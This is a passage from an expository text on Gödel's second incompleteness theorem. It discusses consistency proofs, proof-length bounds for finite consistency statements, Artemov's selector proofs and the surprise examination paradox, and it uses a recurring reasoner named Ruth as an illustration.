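Someone who trusts PA can add Con(PA) to it as a new axiom to get a theory PA₁. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then it is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and PA₁ is sound as well. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency. Adding Con(PA₁) gives PA₂, and so on. Even a theory that combines all of these has axioms that a program can list, so the theorem applies to it too.

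In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel concluded from this that nobody can consistently claim both that they see a particular list of axioms is correct and that the list contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

Replacing the whole series with the single axiom "This theory, including this axiom, is consistent" makes the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that PA proves to be equivalent to Con(PA + C), where PA + C is PA with C as an extra axiom. PA + C proves C, since C is one of its axioms, so it proves its own consistency. It also meets the derivability conditions, because it extends PA by only one axiom. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + C is inconsistent, so PA proves that C is false.

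Suppose Ruth writes on page 201 of a notebook that the first 200 pages are consistent. Her remark is not one of the sentences it describes. If she writes instead that the whole notebook is consistent, including page 201, her remark also describes itself. This does no harm in a notebook about a mill, but it leads to a contradiction in a theory that can prove facts about its own proofs.

### Believing that one is inconsistent

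If we instead add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the resulting theory, N, is consistent as long as PA is. If N were inconsistent, PA would disprove the new axiom and therefore prove Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

N also proves its own inconsistency, because any contradiction that follows from PA follows from N. So if PA is consistent, N is a consistent theory that proves the false sentence "N is inconsistent".

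N proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA. No number actually does, so N also proves that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* explains that if an ω-consistent system proves "some number has property P", there must be at least one number for which it does not prove the opposite. N has no such number, yet no contradiction follows, because a proof has only finitely many lines and can rule out only finitely many numbers one by one.

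Smullyan makes a similar point about reasoners. Someone who believes that she is inconsistent may be consistent, but she must have at least one false belief. This is because if she is consistent, her belief that she is inconsistent is false, and if she is inconsistent, her beliefs cannot all be true.

The theory N also shows why adding Con(PA) is safe only if PA is sound, not merely consistent. If PA is consistent, so is N, but adding Con(N) to N produces a contradiction because N already proves that N is inconsistent.

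### What the theorem leaves open

A consistent theory's inability to prove its own consistency is no reason to doubt the theory. By explosion, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so trusting a theory because it proves its own consistency would be like trusting someone because he says he always tells the truth. If PA proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Smullyan dismisses as "sheer nonsense" a populariser's claim that, because of Gödel's theorem, we can never know that arithmetic is consistent.

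The theorem also allows other theories to prove that PA is consistent, as ZFC does. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved this using only a weak theory of arithmetic and a form of induction that goes beyond the natural numbers. PA does not prove this induction principle, so his proof does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

How much a consistency proof helps depends on what a person already accepts. Someone who doubts that ZFC is consistent will not be reassured by a proof in a stronger theory. Gentzen's proof is more informative because it does not assume all of PA, so someone who is unsure about PA's induction axioms but finds Gentzen's principle clear when applied to simple properties can learn something from it.

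*Languages with Self Reference II* distinguishes between reading a formal theory of an agent's beliefs as the agent's own conclusions and reading it as someone else's theory about those conclusions. The second incompleteness theorem limits what an agent can conclude about her own consistency, but a colleague who starts from different axioms might be able to prove that she is consistent.

A person can believe that PA is consistent without a proof. She may think that its axioms are obviously true of the numbers and that true sentences cannot contradict one another. Or she may be impressed that mathematicians have used PA for over a century without finding a contradiction. The theorem is about what follows from PA's axioms, so it does not undermine either reason.

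However, these reasons would not help a type 4 reasoner who wanted to believe that all her beliefs are consistent. In Smullyan's version, it makes no difference why she believes it, because she can use the belief as a premise at step 3 whether it came from a lucky guess or a proof. She can safely believe that PA is consistent if PA is sound, but if she believes a sentence like the islander's, she cannot safely believe that all her beliefs, including this one, are consistent.

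### Whether the theorem applies to people

Whittle finds this puzzling because someone who accepts a theory would presumably also accept that it is consistent, so a theory of everything she believes about a subject ought to prove its own consistency. The philosopher Haim Gaifman concluded from Gödel's theorem that self-reflection "cannot encompass the whole of our reasoning". Whittle replies that the theorem applies only to theories that meet certain conditions, and that some reasonable theories don't meet all of them. To apply the theorem to people, we need to ask whether their beliefs meet the conditions.

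The first condition is that a program could list the beliefs. If we count only what a person has thought about and accepted, she has finitely many beliefs, so such a program exists even if nobody could write it. An imaginary reasoner who believed every true sentence of arithmetic, and no false ones, would not meet the condition, because no program could list those sentences. She would believe that PA is consistent, that PA₁ is consistent, and so on.

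Some philosophers use Gödel's work to argue that human minds go beyond any program, but their argument does not show this. They suppose that a program lists every mathematical sentence I accept. I could then construct a sentence G that does not follow from the list and see that G is true. But if I accept G, it should have been on the list. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* replies that I could see that G is true only if I believed that the sentences on the list were consistent. Believing that my mathematical beliefs are consistent would not be enough, because I would also have to know that they are exactly the sentences on the list, and nobody knows this about a complete list of her own beliefs.

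The second condition is closure, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Smullyan admits this would take something like immortality. Ruth's beliefs are not closed, but that alone does not exempt her from the argument about the islander. The argument has only four steps, which anyone can follow in a minute, so she needs to believe only a few obvious consequences of her beliefs for it to apply.

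A better defence for Ruth is that she may not reason as the argument assumes. It assumes that if she believed the islander was a knight, she would believe what he said and notice that she believed he was a knight. A type 4 reasoner is certain of such things. But Ruth once held three incompatible beliefs about Hale without noticing, so she knows that she sometimes fails to draw conclusions or to notice what she believes. Still, these conclusions are easy, and she might be fairly confident that she would draw them.

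If so, Ruth can still change her mind. Smullyan assumes that his reasoner keeps believing the rules of the island whatever happens, though he says that he and his readers would start to doubt them. Ruth would reach a contradiction from only a few premises, so she should stop fully believing at least one of them, as with the dates about Hale. The argument shows that the premises cannot all be true, but she does not have to keep believing them all and become inconsistent.

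The third condition is that the believer's beliefs are transparent to her. Otherwise, she may believe "my beliefs are consistent" without believing Con(T), even if T is the theory of everything that follows from her beliefs. Similarly, Ruth could believe that the owner of the mill in 1865 was honest without believing that Hale was honest, if she did not know that Hale was the owner.

Transparency also has an odd consequence. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* considers what follows, in PA, from my beliefs. If this notion of following meets the derivability conditions, Löb's theorem applies to it. Suppose I believe that "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow from my beliefs. My beliefs then also imply that if it does follow, 1 + 1 = 3, because an "if" sentence with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, "1 + 1 = 3" then follows from my beliefs. So I can believe that it does not follow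 only if it does follow.

It seems absurd that people cannot consistently believe that their own beliefs are consistent. Ruth believes that "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow from her beliefs about arithmetic, and this hardly commits her to thinking that 1 + 1 = 3. According to the textbook, the notion of following from her beliefs meets the derivability conditions without further assumptions about belief. But the first condition requires that whenever something follows from her beliefs, it also follows from her beliefs that it does. If belief is a notion that arithmetic does not define, this holds only if she also believes that she believes the premises. Ruth cannot always do this, since she knows the name of the mill's first engineer but remembers it only when somebody says it. It is more plausible that human belief fails to meet the condition than that nobody can consistently hold a belief as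 ordinary as Ruth's.

A reasoner who met all the conditions might have only true beliefs, and she would then be consistent. But she could not believe that she was consistent without becoming inconsistent. Rationality can therefore hardly require this belief, and she would be missing a truth about herself through no fault in her reasoning.

Gödel's theorem matters less for Ruth, because the preface to her book already gives her good reason to think that her beliefs as a whole are inconsistent. She would not want to believe that they are consistent even if there were no such theorem. She may want to believe that smaller parts of them are consistent, such as the arithmetic she uses to add up the weavers' wages or the dates on a single page of notes. The theorem does not prevent her from believing this, and she can verify the dates by comparing them.

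## What checks of limited depth can establish

Ruth can verify the dates on a single page because it is a small part of her notes. A reasoner can also limit a check by depth, looking for contradictions only among proofs up to a certain length. For a formal theory T, Con_n(T) states that no proof in T of length n or less ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it can prove Con_n(T) for each particular n, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove Con(T), which states that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction.

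### Going through the short proofs

The length of a proof here is the number of symbols it has when written in 0s and 1s. There are only 2ⁿ strings of n symbols, and checking whether a string is a proof is mechanical, so a proof of Con_n(T) can list every string up to length n and confirm by calculation that none of them proves a contradiction. Counting lines gives a very different measure, as Pudlák (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs*, because a proof with few lines may contain enormous formulas. It would also make an exhaustive check of PA impossible, since each of PA's infinitely many axioms is a one-line proof of itself.

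Such a proof is far too long to write out. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of a thousand 0s and 1s, each enough to encode only about 125 letters of ordinary text.

The general statement "for every n, Con_n(T)" is equivalent to Con(T), so a consistent T cannot prove it. T proves Con_n(T) separately for each n, but no single proof covers every n. This is why the theory N, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, can prove Con_n(PA) for each n without contradicting itself.

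As with Con(T), a proof of Con_n(T) in T is no evidence that the sentence is true, because an inconsistent theory proves it too. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) makes this point about a similar series of sentences, each about one possible proof. The evidence has to come from the search, or from a proof in a theory one already trusts.

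### How long a proof of Con_n(T) must be

In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether T can prove Con_n(T) much faster than by exhaustive search. He had shown that the proof must have length at least n^ε, where ε is some positive number that depends on T. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes this result and his own later ones, which give a narrower range:

| Length of the shortest proof of Con_n(T) in T | Where the bound applies |
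|---|---|
| At least n^ε | Consistent theories with enough arithmetic and quickly recognisable axioms |
| At least about n/(log n)² | Proof systems with a rule for naming an object known to exist |
| At most a fixed power of n | PA, standard set theory, and theories with finitely many axioms that can code sequences |
| At most about n | Theories of this last, finite kind, with the naming rule |

The lower bounds come from a finite version of Gödel's argument. For each n, there is a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T of length n or less". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and T could prove it false by checking that proof. Since T is consistent, the sentence is true and all its proofs are longer than n. Pudlák explains that a short proof leads from the finite consistency statement to this sentence, so a very short proof of the consistency statement would give a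 proof of the sentence of length n or less, which is impossible.

Pudlák proved the upper bounds using partial truth definitions. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. A proof of length n contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA can therefore prove, without a separate check of each proof, that every line of such a proof is true and hence that no line is a contradiction.

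Friedman's bound gives another way to prove Gödel's theorem. If T could prove Con(T), it could prove Con_n(T) for any particular n by substituting n into the general statement. That proof would be only about as long as n written in binary, which for large n is shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

These bounds matter to anyone who doubts PA and wants reassurance about proofs that people might actually write. The mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that PA is consistent. In a discussion of how to convince him, Timothy Chow asked about the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied by citing Pudlák's lower bound, which implies that a proof of this claim in PA needs about 10²⁹⁵ symbols, ignoring a constant factor. Set theory proves the claim quickly, but that would not reassure someone who doubts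 PA.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only such finite claims meaningful. She might accept some weaker theory S and read a proof in S that PA has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that if T is sufficiently stronger than S, no fixed power of n limits the length of the shortest proofs in S that T has no contradiction of length n or less. If he is right, any proof Ulphia could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and she might still think it worth looking for a longer contradiction. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P and NP are different, so one is probably very hard to find.

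### A contradiction too long to find

Let PA* be PA plus the axiom "PA has a proof of a contradiction of length at most K", where K is a vast number such as 10¹⁰⁰. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, and its negation can be proved in PA by checking every proof of length up to K. PA* is therefore inconsistent.

Its shortest contradiction is nevertheless extremely long:

1. Suppose PA* has a proof of a contradiction with m symbols.
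2. Put "if PA has a contradiction of length at most K, then …" in front of each line, and fill in the small steps this requires. The result is a proof in PA that the new axiom leads to a contradiction.
3. PA therefore proves that the new axiom is false, which is Con_K(PA). The proof is longer than m symbols, but only by a factor that depends on the length of the axiom.
4. By Pudlák's lower bound, any proof of Con_K(PA) in PA has at least about K/(log K)² symbols, so m cannot be much smaller than this.

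For K = 10¹⁰⁰, the bound in step 4 is about 10⁹⁵, ignoring its constant factor. Even if step 2 makes the proof ten thousand times longer, m is still more than 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A larger K compensates for any constant factor, so for any depth that a search could reach, some inconsistent theory of this kind passes.

Yet anyone who trusts PA can quickly see that PA* is inconsistent, because she knows that the added axiom is false and that PA can refute it by calculation. This reasoning can be written as a short proof in set theory. Reaching the contradiction takes a very long derivation only for someone who works from the axioms of PA*. The example of thirty guests in twenty-nine rooms was similar, since counting shows at once that the guests can't each have their own room, while resolution takes a very long time to derive this.

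### What a passed check is worth

If a search to depth n finds no contradiction and the searcher made no mistake, Con_n(T) is true. This is useful to a bounded reasoner even if T is inconsistent. If she never writes a proof longer than a little under n/2 symbols, she will never prove both a sentence and its negation, because joining the two proofs would give a contradiction of length n or less. She also cannot use explosion to prove arbitrary claims, because she would have to reach a contradiction first.

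An agent whose beliefs pass these checks may still prove false sentences. PA*, for example, passes every feasible check, but she can derive from its new axiom, in a line or two, that PA is inconsistent.

A passed check is good evidence that T has no contradictions at all only if the search was likely to find one had it existed, as with Ruth's search for signs of a rebuilding. If she starts with a credence of 0.1 that a theory is inconsistent, her credence should fall to about 0.011 when the theory passes a search that would expose nine out of ten inconsistent theories, but only to about 0.099 when the search would expose one in a hundred. A modest search has no chance of finding a contradiction in PA*, so her credence should not change when PA* passes.

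An agent who treats a passed check as strong evidence of consistency has to assume that inconsistent theories of the relevant sort usually have short contradictions. Logic does not guarantee this. If a computable function of the length of a set of first-order axioms limited the length of their shortest contradiction, an algorithm could search up to that limit and determine whether the axioms were consistent. No algorithm can do this for every set of axioms, so no such function exists.

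History offers some support, since Russell's contradiction in set theory and the one Berkeley pointed to in the early calculus each take only a few lines to derive. But people would have found only short contradictions even if most were long, because they cannot find the long ones. The origin of the axioms is better evidence. PA* was constructed to have a long contradiction, whereas mathematicians chose PA's axioms because they seemed true of the natural numbers. If one of PA's axioms contained an ordinary mistake, a century of varied use would probably have exposed it.

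A reason to expect consistency can justify more confidence than many passed checks. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, draw a similar distinction for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. One might conclude that there are infinitely many because many have been found. One might also estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime by treating the two events as independent, which explains why there should be infinitely many. Such a reason can also fail. The same estimate suggests infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that one number in each pair is even.

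### Certifying each finite part

Besides checking proofs up to a given length, a theory such as PA can prove that proofs of any length are free of contradiction, if they use only a fixed finite set of its axioms. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. For example, PA has a truth definition that covers its first thousand axioms in some standard order, and it can prove that these axioms are true and do not lead to a contradiction. Some proofs from these axioms contain sentences too complex for the definition, but PA can show how to rewrite the proofs without those sentences.

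This goes much further than Con_n(PA), because it covers proofs of every length that use those thousand axioms. Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would lie in one of these finite parts. But if PA is consistent, it cannot combine these results into a proof of Con(PA).

PA can prove that, for each finite part of its axioms, it has a proof that the part is consistent. To conclude that every part is consistent, it would need the principle that whatever it proves on this subject is true. That principle is a form of self-trust, and by Löb's theorem PA can prove that a statement is true if provable only when it already proves the statement. The method also depends on PA having infinitely many axioms. If a consistent theory with enough arithmetic has only finitely many axioms, one of its finite parts is the whole theory, whose consistency it cannot prove.

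### Giving up multiplication

Adding the axiom "This theory, including this axiom, is consistent" to PA produces a contradiction. The logician Dan Willard found weaker theories that remain consistent with an axiom of this kind added. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he calls them self-justifying.

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes a family of these theories in which multiplication is a relation between three numbers. Such a theory can prove that 3 times 4 is 12, but it cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. The diagonal lemma depends on this fact, so Gödel's argument does not apply to these theories.

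These theories also use a restricted notion of proof called a semantic tableau, which refutes a sentence by dividing it into cases and finding a contradiction in each. The restriction is essential because the second incompleteness theorem applies in full if the theory gains every sentence of the form "A or not A" as a logical axiom. Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others had earlier shown that natural theories cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, even if all they prove about the growth of numbers is that every number has a successor.

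Willard's theory proves its own consistency because he added that consistency as an axiom, so the axiom is not independent evidence that the theory is consistent. The reason to believe the axiom is his separate proof that adding it does not make the theory inconsistent. Someone who accepts that proof learns that a consistent reasoner can believe she is consistent if her arithmetic is weak enough. Peano arithmetic (PA) is too strong, and so is the arithmetic of anyone who accepts that all numbers can be multiplied.

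### Describing the axioms differently

In 1960 Solomon Feferman kept all of PA and changed the description of its axioms. His description takes the axioms in order and counts each one only if it and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, every axiom qualifies, so the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA.

PA can prove that the qualifying axioms are consistent by considering two cases:

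- Every initial stretch of the list is consistent. A contradiction from the qualifying axioms would use only finitely many of them, so it would lie in one of these stretches, which is impossible.
- Some initial stretch is inconsistent. Then only the axioms before the end of the shortest such stretch qualify, and they are consistent because that stretch is the shortest.

Ruth could do something similar by defining her "reliable notes" as her entries in order, stopping just before the first one that contradicts the entries before it. She would know without reading a page that her reliable notes were consistent, but not which entries they included. Likewise, PA cannot prove that all its axioms qualify, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). Nor can a program tell which axioms qualify simply by carrying out the test in the description, since the test requires determining whether sets of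 sentences are consistent. Gödel's theorem applies to descriptions that a program can use to list the axioms, and Feferman's is not one of them.

J. Barkley Rosser's notion of proof leads to a similar result. A Rosser proof of a sentence is an ordinary proof that is not preceded, in some fixed ordering of proofs, by a proof of the sentence's negation. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, observes that many theories can prove that they have no Rosser proof of 0 = 1. But an inconsistent theory can also lack a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, as long as its first proof that 0 is not 1 comes before its first proof that 0 = 1.

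### Consistency as a series

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency without any unusual description of its axioms. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he treats consistency as an infinite series of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction", and so on. To prove a series in PA, on his account, one needs two things:

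- a selector, which is a mechanical procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of the nth sentence;
- a verifier, which is a single proof in PA that the selector works for every n.

Mathematicians already prove some results this way. To show that PA proves "X implies not not X" for every arithmetical sentence X, logicians describe how to construct a proof for any given X and show that the construction always works. They do this because PA has no single sentence that states the claim for every X. Artemov says anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves such basic facts.

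His simple example of a selector proof of consistency uses the theory that combines PA, PA₁, PA₂ and all the later stages, where each stage adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. Any proof in the combined theory uses finitely many axioms, so the proof belongs to some stage PAₙ. The combined theory has Con(PAₙ) as an axiom, which implies that this proof does not end in a contradiction. The combined theory can therefore rule out a contradiction in each proof, and can verify that this method always works. It still cannot prove the single sentence stating that it is consistent.

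For PA itself, Artemov's selector takes a proof D, computes how complex its sentences are, and chooses a truth definition that covers them. It then shows that every line of D is true, so D does not end with 0 = 1. PA can verify that this procedure succeeds for every D. Different proofs need different truth definitions, and there is no limit on how complex these must be.

For this reason Artemov calls the proof non-compact, meaning that no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all the proofs the selector produces. Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) reports Gadsby's result that a compact selector proof, for which a finite set is enough, can be turned into an ordinary proof of the general statement. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency but not Artemov's. His method still has limits, since PA has no selector proof that PA₁ is consistent.

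### Whether the series expresses consistency

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but they are also true in structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, Con(PA) is false because an extra element counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. That element does not correspond to any finite list of sentences, so it does not show that PA is inconsistent. Every sentence in Artemov's series is still true in these structures. He concludes that PA's failure to prove Con(PA) does not show that it cannot prove its own consistency.

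One reply is that Con(PA) is a sentence about the ordinary numbers and means exactly that PA has no proof of a contradiction. Con(PA) also has interpretations with extra elements, but so does every general statement in PA's language. Mathematicians do not usually say that PA has proved a general statement about numbers when it has proved only that each instance has a proof. They could adopt Artemov's wider notion of proof, but that would change what "PA proves" means.

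Heck raises a more serious problem. A very weak theory of arithmetic can prove something similar about any theory T that includes basic arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. Take any number n. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T can prove this by calculation. The argument works even if T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

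Artemov answered that this was not his proposal, and that he had criticised a notion of consistency that requires only that a proof exist for each n. Heck replied that Artemov's own argument was just an informal proof of the same thing. Requiring an explicit selector does not remove the difficulty. Grobner describes one that checks whether n codes a proof of a contradiction. If n does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, the selector uses the contradiction to prove that n does not. PA can verify that this selector always works.

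Artemov calls such selectors "gerrymandered" and excludes them. He requires an informal mathematical proof that explains why no derivation in the theory ends in a contradiction, and a formal counterpart in PA that shows the informal proof used no assumptions beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on informal judgement, because one has to reject Rosser's notion as a definition of consistency.

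This is a fair reply, but it relies mostly on the informal proof. The formal result could be just as provable for an inconsistent theory, so a person who sees only that result learns nothing about whether the theory is consistent. By contrast, people who reject Rosser's notion are choosing which sentence to prove. Once they have chosen Con(T), a proof of it in a theory they trust is enough, however the proof works.

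Artemov argues that Hilbert wanted a procedure for transforming any derivation into a special form, and a proof that the procedure always succeeds and that no derivation in that form ends in a contradiction. This resembles a selector and a verifier, although Artemov does not claim that Hilbert explicitly defined consistency as a series. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) concludes that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme "to some extent".

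*Provability of Consistency* quotes an objection from a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, who argues that Artemov's result does not revive Hilbert's hope of justifying strong theories by weaker ones. PA typically proves Con(T) for a weaker theory T. If T could prove that every general statement of this kind provable in PA is true, T could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov says that his theorem concerns only what PA's own methods can prove, and does not depend on which methods Hilbert would have considered safe.

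He also points out that Gödel warned in 1931 against reading too much into the theorem. But Gödel's reason was that there might be safe proofs of consistency that the formal theory could not express. PA can express Artemov's proof, so the warning gives it little direct support.

Ruth can find out whether a particular derivation ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line, so she does not need Artemov's selector for that. She would want a consistency proof to cover the derivations that nobody has written yet. The verifier shows that, for each of these derivations, PA can prove that it does not end in a contradiction. Ruth has to trust what PA proves in order to conclude that none of them does.

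## The surprise examination, for limited and unlimited reasoners

Smullyan's type 4 reasoner may be consistent, but she cannot safely believe that she is. There are simpler truths that a particular person cannot believe. Suppose Ruth's teacher tells her, "There is an exam tomorrow, and you do not know it." This may well be true, since he may have set an exam and she may not be sure he is serious. A colleague of his could know this, but Ruth cannot. To know the whole sentence, she would have to know that there is an exam tomorrow. But then the second half would be false, and nobody can know something false.

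### Moore's paradox and blindspots

G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to assert, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did." Yet it might be true, because the speaker may have forgotten going. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, points out that believing such a thing without saying it is just as absurd. His explanation is that anyone who believes "p and q" believes p and believes q. If Ruth believed Moore's sentence about herself, she would believe that she went to the pictures, which would make the second half false. The belief is self-falsifying, meaning that it could be true only if she did not hold it.

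Moore's second kind of example is "p, and I believe that not-p". Ruth could believe this and be right, but only if she believed both p and not-p. Williams considers it irrational to believe either kind of example, because Ruth can see the problem with each after a little thought. "At least one of my beliefs is false" is different, because believing it does not make it false.

Roy Sorensen uses the term "blindspot" for a consistent sentence that a particular person cannot know or cannot rationally believe. Whether a sentence is a blindspot for someone can depend on the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can believe on Sunday that a security code is 390524 and that he will not believe this on Friday. On Friday, if he knows what day it is, he can no longer rationally believe both claims together.

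Joining blindspots with "or" usually gives a sentence that people can believe. Ruth can reasonably believe that either the number of stars is even and she does not believe it, or the number is odd and she does not believe it. The statement in the preface to her book similarly amounts to saying that she falsely believes the first claim, or the second, and so on.

### Five days

Now suppose the teacher announces that there will be an exam on one day from Monday to Friday, and that on the evening before it Ruth will not know that it is the next day. She objects that this is impossible:

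1. If there were no exam by Thursday evening, I would know that it was on Friday. So it cannot be on Friday.
2. If there were no exam by Wednesday evening, I would know that it was on Thursday, because I have already ruled out Friday. So it cannot be on Thursday.
3. The same reasoning rules out Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday.

The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and Ruth is surprised. This is the surprise examination paradox. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, counted nearly a hundred papers about it and found no consensus on where the argument goes wrong.

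Something must be wrong with Ruth's argument, because teachers do make such announcements and keep their word. Her conclusion also undermines itself. If she believes there cannot be a surprise exam and therefore expects none, an exam on any day will surprise her.

### Reading "know" as "prove"

One way to find the mistake is to turn the argument into a mathematical proof. Let T be a standard theory such as ZFC, and let S be the teacher's announcement. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, begin with a reading on which S makes two claims:

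- The exam is on one of the five days.
- If it is possible to prove from S that an exam not held before a certain day must be on that day, then the exam is not on that day.

S refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. On this reading, every step of Ruth's argument works. S implies that if the exam is not held before Friday, it is on Friday. This implication is provable, so by the second claim S also implies that the exam is not on Friday. S then implies that if the exam is not held before Thursday, it is on Thursday, and therefore that it is not on Thursday. The same reasoning rules out the remaining days, so S implies that there is no exam on any of the five days, which contradicts the first claim.

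In 1964, the logician Frederic Fitch had published a similar proof for a two-day version of the puzzle. Chow reports the objection that such a proof makes the teacher's announcement contradictory but does not explain why a Wednesday exam seems to show that the teacher was right. Chow replies that Ruth's argument works only if she gives the announcement this self-referential meaning, but the teacher probably meant something weaker, such as that the exam would surprise her psychologically. The Wednesday exam made only the weaker statement true.

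Kritchman and Raz find a different fault in this reading. Since S is contradictory, Ruth can use it on Tuesday evening to prove both that the exam is on Wednesday and that it is on Thursday, so neither proof gives her knowledge. They amend the reading so that Ruth counts as knowing the day only if she can prove that the exam is on that day and cannot prove that it is on any other.

This small change stops the elimination at its first step. Ruth can still prove from S that an exam not held before Friday is on Friday. But before she can rule out Friday, she must also show that S does not let her prove a different day, which it would do if T and S together were inconsistent. All she can derive is:

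*If T + S is consistent, the exam is not on Friday.*

By Gödel's second theorem, T + S cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so she cannot drop the assumption that it is consistent. To eliminate Thursday, she would have to prove that an exam not held by Wednesday evening is on Thursday. She can prove this only by assuming that T + S is consistent, so she cannot eliminate Thursday. If T + S is consistent, the announcement is true if the exam is held before Friday and false if it is held on Friday.

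Students might also believe that T + S is consistent without a proof. According to Kritchman and Raz, the exam then cannot be on Friday, because on Thursday evening these students will know that it is on Friday. It can still be on any other day, because they cannot prove that T + S is consistent.

But this last point depends on counting only what the students can prove from S. Suppose Ruth is confident that T + S is consistent and so rules out Friday. If there has been no exam by Wednesday evening, she will expect one on Thursday, nearly as confidently as she believes that T + S is consistent. A Thursday exam would then satisfy S without surprising her in the ordinary sense.

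The teacher could respond by amending the announcement to cover anything Ruth can work out from S together with the belief that all her premises, including this one, are consistent. A theory with such an axiom is inconsistent, as PA + C was. Ruth could then prove that the exam was on each of the five days, and on the amended reading she would not know any of them. So the resolution works for a student who relies only on proofs, but a student who uses her own consistency as a premise either expects a Thursday exam or reaches a contradiction.

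Some philosophers object that replacing knowledge with provability turns the paradox into a different problem, a variant of the liar paradox. Chow thinks the knowledge and provability approaches are both reasonable, because the original story is too vague to settle which is right.

Kritchman and Raz also use the elimination argument to give a new proof of Gödel's theorem. They replace the exam day with the count of numbers in a certain range that no short program can output, and show that a theory able to prove its own consistency could rule out every possible count.

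### Students who stop early

Ruth's argument has one step for each day, and a bounded reasoner might not complete them all. A student who eliminates k days, starting with Friday, has 5 − k left:

| Days eliminated | Days left | Days left on which an exam would surprise her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday to Friday | Monday to Thursday |
| 1 | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Wednesday |
| 2 | Monday to Wednesday | Monday and Tuesday |
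| 3 | Monday and Tuesday | Monday |
| 4 | Monday | None |
| 5 | None | None left, but any exam would surprise her |

Each of the first four steps makes the student harder to surprise, but after the fifth she expects no exam, so she is as easy to surprise as someone who never heard the announcement.

A student can stop partway through eliminating days only if she does not think about where she stopped. If she knows that she has eliminated only Friday, she also knows that if there has been no exam by Wednesday evening, she will expect one on Thursday. She can then infer from the announcement that the exam is not on Thursday, which takes her another step.

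The teacher could try to avoid the contradiction by making a prediction about one particular limited student. Suppose the student is a computer program that each evening lists all the proofs in Peano arithmetic up to N symbols long. The teacher announces that there will be an exam during the week, and that on the evening before it this program will not find a proof, from his announcement, that the exam is the next day. His announcement quotes the program in full. It allows that a longer proof may exist.

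If N is large enough, the announcement is still false. The proof that an exam not held before Friday is on Friday takes only a few lines. PA also has a short proof that the program will find this proof, since the program lists every proof up to N symbols. The announcement therefore implies that the exam is not on Friday, and the same reasoning rules out the other days. All these proofs fit within N symbols, so on Sunday evening the program finds a proof that the announcement is false. It also finds, for each day, a proof that the announcement implies an exam on that day.

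The teacher cannot avoid this by choosing the day at random, because the program has a proof for whichever day he draws. A random choice does help against a student who reasons with probabilities. If all five days are equally likely, the chance that she will be certain of the exam in advance is only one in five, because that happens only if it falls on Friday. Leaving Friday out of the draw raises that chance to one in four if she knows about it, because Thursday becomes the last day.

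When N is small, the teacher can keep his promise to the program. If N is too small for the first proof, the program finds nothing, and an exam on any day keeps the promise. Each later step needs a longer proof, because it has to establish what the program would find at the step before. For some values of N, the program can therefore work out on Thursday evening that the exam is on Friday, but cannot work out on Wednesday evening that it is on Thursday. An exam on any day from Monday to Thursday would then keep the promise.

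A large N does not cause this trouble if the teacher adopts the amended reading of Kritchman and Raz. He now promises only that the program will not find a proof of the right day while finding no proof of any other. The program cannot rule out Friday in this case, for the following reason:

1. Suppose it could find a proof, with a few symbols to spare, that the announcement implies the exam is not on Friday.
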